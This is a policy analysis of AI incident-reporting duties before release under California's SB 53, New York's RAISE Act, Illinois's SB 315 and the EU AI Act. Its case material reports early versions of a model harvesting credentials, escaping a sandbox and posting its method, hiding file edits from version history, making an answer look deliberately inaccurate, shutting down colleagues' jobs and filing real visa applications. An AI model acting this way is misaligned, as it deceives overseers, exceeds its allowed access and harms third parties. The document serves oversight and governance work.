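# Reporting AI incidents that happen before public release: internal use and pre-deployment testing

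## What happens to a model before release, and what could be reported

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, run each new model internally for weeks or months before release. Staff test the model and often start working with it. During this period it may do something dangerous, such as breaking into another organisation's computers or hiding its actions from the people who supervise it. There are no customers yet to notice, so it matters whom AI safety laws require the company to tell. This became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but state officials said the break-in did not meet its threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident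 Reporting Regimes*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Researchers define internal use differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) dropped "exclusively" because the word leaves out models that a company sells to the public and also uses for its own sensitive work, such as building the next model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes a public model when staff run it with fewer filters or wider access. The broad definition suits the reporting question better, and it covers any use of a model by the developer's own staff or automated systems, whether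 or not the company ever releases the model.

### From training to release

The developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then puts it through further rounds in which it practises tasks and a grader scores the results. Engineers save copies, called snapshots, along the way. Misbehaviour can already turn up during training, and only the developer is in a position to see it, though imperfectly. Anthropic (2026) described its checks in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document it published about that model. Its tools screened a significant fraction of the transcripts from one phase of training, and experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts from various sources. Anthropic also found a few training episodes in which the model reasoned about how a grader would score it, but its written reasoning showed no sign of this, so anyone reading only the transcripts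 would have missed it.

Evaluation overlaps with training. Staff measure what a snapshot can do and how it behaves, and the developer may invite outsiders to do the same. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for hacking ability, loss of control, weapons-related knowledge and manipulation. This is probably the first chance anyone in a government has to see a failure, and they get it only if the developer invites them. Outside evaluators also see only their own tests, and only while they have access. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before OpenAI released it.

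Employees then begin to use the model for real work, such as writing code, running experiments and helping to train its successor. At this stage, only those employees and whoever reads the company's monitoring logs can see a failure. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast this with public release, after which users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors all produce evidence about a model whether or not its developer cooperates. During internal use, a regulator learns only what the company or a whistleblower decides to pass on. Kwon and Casper also point out that a model may move gradually from experiment into daily reliance, with no single moment that counts as deployment, which is a problem for a law that needs a starting date.

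Outsiders often don't know how long this stage lasts. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Delaney and colleagues think the period has since shortened, though Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI finished one system, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024. Some models may never be released. Safe Superintelligence, for example, says it plans to build one product, a safe superintelligence, so it has no evident reason to sell the models it makes along the way.

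Some developers give a small group of outsiders access to a model before, or instead of, a general release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work and urged them not to run it where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. A partner can notice failures on its own machines but can't see those on anyone else's.

After general release, many more people can notice and report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. That study covered services already in production, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for internal testing. Still, it suggests that automated monitoring alone misses a good deal, and a company testing in private has fewer people to notice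 what the monitors miss.

Pre-release failures can leave traces outside the company when they reach someone else's computer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test at Anthropic that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic reported the episode to the government, even though the applications had gone to the department's own website. An organisation that receives such submissions may have no way to tell that an AI model was responsible.

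### How internal models differ from public ones

A company's staff get its newest model, which is usually its most capable, before customers do. Researchers also sometimes switch off a model's safeguards. A public model refuses certain requests, so testers learn little about whether it has the ability to help make a dangerous virus if they simply ask it. Developers therefore keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and Anthropic used one in a virology trial of Mythos Preview.

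Access matters at least as much. Unlike a customer's chatbot, which can't run code on the developer's servers, an internal model doing research may read the company's private code, write to it, start training runs and call on other AI systems. In 2025 Stix and colleagues could only reason about what such models might have access to, because there was no public evidence. They also argued that companies have weaker incentives to make a model safe for their own staff than for customers, whose trust they need. However, a company knows who its employees are and can log everything they do with a model. How well that works depends on the quality of the logs and what staff do with them.

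Mythos Preview is the best-documented example. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. The company had previously allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. It was worried enough about this model's abilities to hold a 24-hour review first. Roughly a dozen checks ran in parallel, including automated audits of behaviour, tests for deliberate underperformance, and a replay of a week of real coding requests from inside the company. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone would need to run a copy. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended allowing internal use.

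The worst behaviour came afterwards. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for login credentials and in several cases obtained them, including credentials for messaging services Anthropic had chosen not to make available. One version posted internal technical material on a public web page against the wishes of the employee using it. When a researcher asked the model to shut down one evaluation job, it shut down every similar job, including those of other staff. Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment, nearly all with early versions, and acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first gave staff the model.

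The system card gives fairly mundane reasons why the review missed this. The automated auditor struggles to imitate very long working sessions. The worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes a great many transcripts. The company had restricted access to a small group during the review, which made the test safer but narrower than real use, and a 24-hour deadline pushed people to look for blatant problems. A reporting duty that covered only formal evaluations would have caught little of what went wrong with Mythos Preview, because most of the problems came to light while people were using it.

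Anthropic concluded that the model had been taking reckless shortcuts on its assigned tasks, with no separate hidden goal, and that the final version was greatly improved. That may well be right, but these details come from the company's own account, and a developer that saw the same things and published less would look safer to outsiders.

### Which events might count

A rule that captures one of these incidents can easily miss the next, because they differ in kind.

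Some incidents do harm outside the company, and the Hugging Face break-in is a clear example. The visa applications are a less clear case. They reached a real government website, but the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

A containment failure, in which a model reaches systems it was meant to be kept from, can also happen without harm. In one test of Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a "sandbox", a closed-off computer, and to send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was meant to reach only a few services, but the model gained access to the open internet and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The tester had requested the escape, so it is a measurement of ability, and only the posting was a failure. Anthropic added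 that the sandbox was separate from the computers that held the model's weights.

Deception of the developer is harder to find because it is meant to escape notice. An early Mythos version got the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method it had been told not to use, then reasoned that its final submission should not look too accurate. Another edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes from showing up in the project's version history. Anthropic estimated that such cases occurred in under 0.001 percent of interactions and saw no clear ones in the final version. Under a duty to report deception, companies can report only what they detect, so a developer with better monitoring will have more to report.

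Model weights can be stolen without any model misbehaving. The thief could be a hacker, an employee or, in theory, the model itself. Any harm comes later and elsewhere, after someone with a copy has removed the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues doubt that outsiders would find an internal model easier to steal than a public one, so they concentrate on insiders.

A worrying test result could also be reported, though it is not an event in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Nobody was hurt and nothing escaped, so a duty to report incidents would not have revealed this finding, even though it was arguably the most useful fact about the model that a government could have learned in March 2026.

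Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include events that have not yet caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy definitions, including that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), require harm to have occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), argues that near misses and early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels. It says broad mandatory triggers would bury serious cases under trivial ones and make companies more reluctant to share information. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which would have to do the reporting, so the argument is self-interested, but the worry about volume is reasonable. The case for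 voluntary reporting is weaker before release, when most of what there is to report hasn't hurt anyone yet. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields routinely collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

### Incident reports and periodic reports

A developer can give a government this information in an incident report or a periodic risk report. The Frontier Model Forum describes an incident report as a formal, one-way notice from a company to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. A periodic risk report gives the developer's current assessment of its models and is due on a schedule, even if nothing has gone wrong. California requires its largest developers to submit both. New York will too from January 2027, and the National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, lists them as separate obligations.

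*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that incident reporting burdens companies only when an adverse event occurs, and that regulators can require more paperwork for worse events. Kwon and Casper see a weakness in such reports, which capture failures but leave out the ordinary operations that came before them. An official who has never seen normal internal use has little to compare an accident with.

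Periodic reports can supply that background and include worrying test results. But California and New York ask only for summaries of risk assessments, not the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check those summaries in either law. The reports are also infrequent. Mythos Preview's internal period before its announcement lasted six weeks, so all of it could have fallen between two quarterly reports.

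Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer update its report within 14 days if an internal system is riskier than any model it has already released and the earlier argument for the system's safety no longer holds. Otherwise, the developer would report every three months. A serious and unforeseen incident would also call for a new safety argument, which would link the two kinds of report. Something similar already happens informally. In the system card for two later models, Anthropic wrote of "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and pointed to its August 2026 Risk Report.

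### Five choices in any reporting duty

Wei and Heim, researchers at RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide the design of an AI incident reporting system into seven dimensions, including its policy goal, how far a risk must have materialised to be reported, and whether reporters stay anonymous. For events before release, most of the debate is about five choices.

1. Which events trigger a report? Lawmakers can wait for deaths, injuries or large losses, or they can include events that only raised the risk. California's definition does some of both, since deception of the developer can qualify without any injury.

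2. At which stage of a model's life does the duty begin? Product regulation traditionally starts when something goes on sale. Drug regulation starts earlier, during trials. A law on AI could start at training, at internal use, or at release, and the events at Anthropic show how much falls in between.

3. Who receives the report? In California it is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, in New York an office within the Department of Financial Services. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a mandate to report does not create the capacity to respond, so the choice of recipient is partly a question of staff and expertise.

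4. Who may see it afterwards? Charnock and colleagues would publish high-level summaries and keep sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. Delaney and colleagues want information about defences against insiders in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use it as a guide. They also want developers to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read whatever they publish. Secrecy has a price, though: other developers can't learn from a failure they never hear about.

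5. What protection does the reporter get? A company that expects a penalty for every admission has a reason to define its incidents narrowly, or to look less hard for them. An employee who goes to a regulator risks a career. A developer would probably accept a broad trigger more readily if its reports stayed confidential and prompt, truthful reporting earned some relief from penalties, but a regulator that gives up too much of its power to punish loses a means of making companies report at all.

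## What California, New York and Illinois require

California was the first US state to write these choices into law, and New York and Illinois mostly copied them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

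The three laws cover essentially the same companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework or send the state anything about internal use.

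A failure during internal use can count as a reportable incident under all three laws, depending on what happened. None of them limits incident reports to released models. The laws apply to a company once it begins a large enough training run, and they define catastrophic risk to include harm from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment.

The laws may have two gaps before release. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so, read literally, they don't cover an early snapshot that hasn't yet reached that figure. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so before release it may not cover a model that a San Francisco company uses only in its own offices there.

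### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Each law has the same four categories of critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
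4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The three states' statutes word these categories identically, and their definitions of catastrophic risk match. The texts compared here are AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian act; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An event that qualifies in one state should qualify in the others, unless officials or courts interpret the shared wording differently.

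Except in the deception category, developers have to report an incident only after someone is hurt or something is damaged. The theft of an unreleased model's weights, for example, is reportable only if death or bodily injury follows. If a criminal used the stolen model to empty bank accounts, the weights category wouldn't apply. If someone did get hurt, the developer would have to find out that its own stolen model was responsible, perhaps months later and in another country. These laws don't require a warning straight after the theft, when it would be most useful because the authorities could still try to limit the damage.

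The category for catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

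The definition describes a risk, while the category requires "harm resulting from the materialization" of that risk. On a strict reading, a developer must report only after a disaster on the stated scale. On a looser reading, smaller harm is enough if the danger that caused it could have led to such a disaster. Suppose an unsupervised model broke into a hospital's computers and did $2 million of damage. This would qualify only on the looser reading, and only if the same attack could foreseeably have caused a billion dollars of damage. The strict reading seems more natural, since a risk of fifty deaths hasn't materialised until people have died, but the texts are ambiguous. A break-in that harmed nobody would not qualify on either reading.

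None of the laws defines "loss of control." Even if the phrase covers a model that escapes its sandbox and operates on the open internet for a week, the incident would fall outside that category if it injured no one.

### Deception of the developer

Deception is the only category of incident that a developer may have to report when nobody has been harmed, so it is the most important category before release. The definition has several elements, and an event must satisfy all of them.

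The model must use "deceptive techniques", which the laws don't define. A model that openly ignores an instruction hasn't deceived anyone. A lot of worrying behaviour is open in this way, including the reckless shortcuts that Anthropic saw in early versions of Mythos Preview.

The model must also deceive the frontier developer, so lying to a customer, an outside evaluator or the owner of a website doesn't qualify unless it misleads the developer as well. And the deception must serve to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". A model that hides its actions from a logging system clearly qualifies. A model that falsely claims to have finished a task has misled its developer too, but whether it has subverted a control is debatable. The wording also seems to require judging the deception's purpose. Companies often look for evidence of purpose in a model's written reasoning, but Anthropic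 found during training that this reasoning may show no sign of it.

Developers build scenarios that tempt a model to deceive them. Without an exception for evaluations, a company might have to send the state a report whenever such a test worked. The exception is fairly narrow, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from METR, also limits it to tests meant to draw out deception. If a model unexpectedly tampered with the logs during a hacking test, the exception should not apply, since the test was about hacking. Broad audits that look for any kind of misconduct, including deception, are harder to classify.

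Because of this exception, companies don't have to report as incidents the results of tests designed to find out whether a model can deceive its developer, even though those tests produce some of the best evidence that it can.

Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The laws don't give a baseline for the increase or specify how large it must be to count as material. If a model edits a file without permission and disguises the change, a company lawyer could argue that this has nothing to do with fifty deaths or a billion dollars. A safety researcher could answer that evading the developer's control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, and that the model has just shown it can do so on a small scale. Both arguments fit the text. The company makes the first judgement, and if it decides the risk hasn't materially increased, the state may never hear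 of the event.

### Earlier drafts

California's lawmakers first considered a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have directly regulated models before release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, describes its main provisions. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, including the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to assess the model before deployment, hire an outside auditor and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have asked for unredacted copies of the developer's records.

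SB 1047 also allowed penalties without injury, if a developer's model posed an imminent risk to public safety. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on its recommendations.

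Amendments also weakened SB 53 as it went through the legislature. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the concessions that sponsors made to opponents after the committee passed an early version by 10 votes to 0. One concession limited "certain categories of critical safety incidents" to events "that actually result in harm", so some categories had previously included events that hurt nobody. The analysis does not name those categories, but they are most likely weight theft and loss of control, since both now count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The amendments also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

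The whistleblower part of SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition. Its weights category includes damage to property as well as injury, and the definition covers foundation models below the computing threshold as well as above it. The definition only helps determine which employees are protected, namely those who work on the risk of such incidents. These employees can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a near miss that the employer has no duty to report.

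The legislature's reasoning helps to explain the emphasis on harm. In SB 53's opening findings, lawmakers wrote that incident reporting systems allow the monitoring of AI's "post-deployment impacts". The committee justified the periodic reports on internal use differently, arguing that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. Lawmakers seem to have expected incident reports to deal mainly with released models and the periodic reports to deal with the rest. If so, a harm threshold for incidents is easier to defend, but the periodic reports become much more important.

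New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called a complete rewrite. Legislators won some changes before she signed the act in December 2025, on the understanding that most of the text would follow California's. S. 8828 then repealed the article the legislature had passed and replaced it with one that uses California's four categories. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final version kept the original 72-hour deadline but lowered the fines and omitted third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Illinois adopted the same four categories and added a yearly independent audit. All three states now have the harm requirement that California's sponsors accepted late in the 2025 session.

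### Deadlines and fines

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York gives them 72 hours and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, and its fines are the same as New York's, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). In California and New York, these fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

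The deadlines also start at different moments. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover a critical safety incident. A company could spend weeks debating whether a model's odd behaviour amounted to deception, then argue that it had discovered nothing until the debate ended. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours from when they know enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which makes delay harder to justify. The difference is likely to matter most before release, when there may be no injury to make it obvious that an incident has occurred.

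All three laws also require a developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The authority need not be the office that handles ordinary reports. The event must already fit one of the four categories of critical safety incident, although Kodama and Chen's table of deadlines lists imminent-risk incidents on a separate line, which could suggest a fifth. If a company learned that someone had stolen its weights and was about to use them in an attack, the 24-hour rule, strictly read, would not apply until somebody had been hurt. The company would be reckless to stay silent, and other laws might require it to report the threat, but this rule probably would not.

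Developers may eventually be able to report incidents to the federal government instead. Each state can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, and a company that follows it satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York would still require a copy of each report. California's SB 53 has no such condition, so Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives the state's reports, might not learn of incidents if it designated a federal rule that didn't provide for sharing them.

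### Where internal use comes in

An incident report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Illinois's law is slightly inconsistent because it requires the state's form to include the question about internal use but omits it from a separate list of what developers must disclose.

The answer could help officials see how many incidents happen inside companies. It doesn't widen the duty to report, though, because a developer fills in the form only after deciding that the event fits one of the four categories. The laws also don't define "internal use". The term surely covers an employee writing code with an unreleased model, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that is still in training, or one that an outside evaluator is testing at the developer's invitation.

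The internal-use summary covers more than incident reports because a large frontier developer must file it even when nothing has gone wrong. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from internal use of its own models. In California, these summaries go to Cal OES, whose filing page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers to one portal for both incident reports and summaries.

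The requirement is weak because it covers "any" assessment, so a company that makes none has nothing to summarise. The laws don't specify how often a developer must assess its internal models or what an assessment should contain, and they don't require a company to file a statement that it made none. If Cal OES received nothing from a developer one quarter, it could not tell from that alone whether the developer had neglected its duty, chosen a longer schedule or made no assessment.

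Other provisions make it harder for a company to avoid assessing internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its assessments when it decides whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so if it has promised to assess every new model before staff rely on it, it must do so, and will then have an assessment to summarise.

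But each company decides what to promise. The committee analysis notes that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A cautious company might commit to assessing each snapshot that staff use. Another might promise only one review a year, or limit reviews to models above a high capability threshold, and send equally sparse summaries. The word "extensively" also leaves room for interpretation, since a model that a dozen researchers use to design its successor may not count as extensively used, even though the stakes could be high.

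Illinois partly fixes this. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year, and the audit covers the framework and the duty to send internal-use summaries. The auditor may see unredacted material, so it could discover that a company had promised assessments and not made them, but it could not require more than the framework promised. The act takes effect in 2027, a year before the duty to publish a framework begins. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require summaries of any assessments but not a framework that commits a company to making them. The same companies will, however, already have frameworks under California's law.

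### Who may see the summaries

An earlier draft of SB 53 required developers to publish their risk assessments of internal models. Amendments in September 2025 replaced this requirement with a confidential summary to Cal OES. New York and Illinois followed California's approach, with some differences in how officials may handle the documents.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
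| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Alternative to a three-month schedule | The developer sets it and informs Cal OES | The developer requests it and the office must agree | The developer proposes it and the agency must agree |
| Officials with access | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff with authorisation to know | Staff of the agency and attorney general with a specific need to know |
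| Sharing with other government bodies | The list of reports that officials may pass on omits summaries | Allowed at the office's discretion | The list of reports that officials may pass on omits summaries |

California lets a developer choose any reasonable timetable if it puts the timetable in writing. A six-month schedule might qualify.

California's attorney general and Cal OES may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. It doesn't explicitly forbid sharing them, but the omission and the need-to-know rule together suggest that Cal OES shouldn't pass them on. If a summary described a model with alarming hacking abilities, Cal OES would have no clear authority to forward it to a federal agency with the expertise to judge it. New York's office does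 have that authority, and it must consider sending summaries to the state's attorney general.

All three states also intend to exempt the summaries from public records requests. New York's S. 8828 appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The reference may have been copied from California's law, where the equivalent duty is in the transparency section, the counterpart of section 1421. The New York office must still provide a confidential way to submit the summaries, so the intention is fairly clear, but someone requesting a summary could try to exploit the error.

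SB 53 does little to address Kwon and Casper's objection that officials can't independently check the summaries. The law bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives them a reason to be careful, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. New York's office can write regulations and may be able to use them to ask for more detail.

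Changing the definitions will be slower in California than in the other two states. California's Department of Technology must review the law each year, but the review covers the definitions of frontier models and frontier developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Officials in New York, from 2028, and Illinois, from 2029, must include any recommended changes to the law in a yearly report, and could recommend changing the four categories. The reports will also contain anonymised information about incidents. If companies have reported hardly any, officials will have to work out whether few occurred or the definition excluded most of them.

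## What the EU AI Act requires before a model reaches the market

The three state laws explicitly mention internal use. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, doesn't clearly do so, and lawyers have to work out from other provisions whether it applies to a model that only the developer's staff can use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the question is open. The answer is clearer for models that a company later sells, because some duties begin during training.

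The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, describes these risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and able to have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models and their developers, which the Act calls "providers".

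The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets duties that took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies can also sign and follow the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

### Notice during training

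The provider's first duty, under Article 52, is to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of the provider expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notice must include the estimated computing power and the method of calculating it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the guidelines explicitly state that a provider may have to notify before training is complete, and therefore before the model reaches the market.

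The AI Office may therefore learn that a model exists months before any customer does. California has no equivalent notice requirement. New York will require large developers to register, but Kwon and Casper note that registration identifies the companies, not the systems they run internally. The EU notice is still limited, since officials can learn little about what the model can do from an estimate of computing power, and nothing about what has gone wrong with it.

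### Duties over the whole lifecycle

Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the guidelines, these duties last for the model's whole lifecycle. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and to continue through all later development, deployment and use. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* adds that the Commission treats the model as the same one throughout, unless another company modifies it significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a modification as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

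Under this approach, all the snapshots that staff test and use during development count as one model. The state laws may miss an early snapshot that hasn't yet reached their computing threshold. This is less of a problem under the EU rules because the lifecycle starts with the training run and the notice depends on what the provider expects.

The Code makes the duties more concrete. Signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's lifecycle and to evaluate the model again when the computing power used to train it or to produce its answers, or its tools and permissions, cross set thresholds. A developer may therefore have to re-evaluate an unreleased coding model before letting it start training runs by itself. Signatories also agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Read literally, this could oblige a company to stop work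 on a model it hasn't offered to anyone.

Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must defend their models against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, and that stricter measures may apply to models further along in development. Signatories must also generally bring in independent evaluators for a new frontier model. The Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days before release. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days.

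### The model report

Signatories also have to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report with detailed evaluation results and descriptions of the model's capabilities. Kwon and Casper note that the Code ties this report to "placing a model on the market", which means making it available commercially in the EU for the first time. For a model that stays inside the company, they expect the AI Office to receive mainly the safety framework, which describes the provider's processes at a high level.

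A report on a released model can still reveal something about unreleased ones. It must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. An official who read that a company planned to improve its chatbot with a more capable internal model would at least know to ask about that model.

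The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. Giving the model access to more tools could be such a change. But the provider decides what counts as material, and Kwon and Casper worry that small changes to an internal system could add up to a large one without triggering an update.

### Models that a company never releases

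Several provisions suggest that the Act doesn't apply before release. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models and leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(1) applies the Act to AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

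Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should apply once the models reach the market. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret its articles. This one adds that the duties should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

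The Commission's account of the lifecycle, by contrast, suggests that what happens before release matters. It starts a model's lifecycle at pre-training and expects notice before training ends, which would make little sense otherwise. The Code also fits this view. It defines use to include the signatory's own use, and it treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, a concern that arises largely inside AI companies.

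But the lifecycle determines only how long the duties last for a model the Act covers, not which models the Act covers. The Code also applies only to models already within the Act's scope. These arguments are therefore good for a model that a company intends to sell, but much weaker for one it will never sell.

One of the two better arguments for wider coverage comes from the guidelines. Freshfields reports that their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company could therefore place a model on the market, in the legal sense, without letting anyone outside the company use it.

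Pistillo finds the other argument the most persuasive. A bare model can't do much until engineers connect it to an interface, tools and computers, and the result is an AI system. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Putting into service includes a company's own use, so most models that staff rely on for real work would count as placed on the market.

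The sentence about purely internal processes in recital 97 complicates this argument. A company would say that the sentence covers exactly this situation and overrides the general rule. A regulator could reply that a recital can't create an exemption missing from the articles, and Pistillo cites several judgments of the EU's Court of Justice for this principle. However, the argument about building models into systems also depends on recital 97, so the regulator would be relying on one sentence and discounting another. The two sentences are consistent if internal use counts as market placement only when it is essential to a product or affects people's rights, which is roughly the position the guidelines take.

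Pistillo also argues that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would then cover specialised systems that a company uses internally but not its internal general-purpose models, which are usually more capable. This is a good argument about what the law should do, but it is less convincing about what the legislators meant. Pistillo acknowledges that other scholars see the duties for general-purpose models as a deliberately light version of the duties for systems.

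### Three models, two readings

The Act's duties begin only at release under the narrow reading, which is based on Article 2(8) and recital 97, but they begin with pre-training under the lifecycle reading.

Under both readings, the Act covers a model already on sale in the EU, because Article 2(8) excludes only what happens before a model is placed on the market. The duties should also continue when staff use the same model internally with fewer filters, since the Commission treats it as one model throughout. The argument that this use is exempt as a purely internal process seems weak, because recital 97 concerns whether a model comes under the Act at all, and this one already has.

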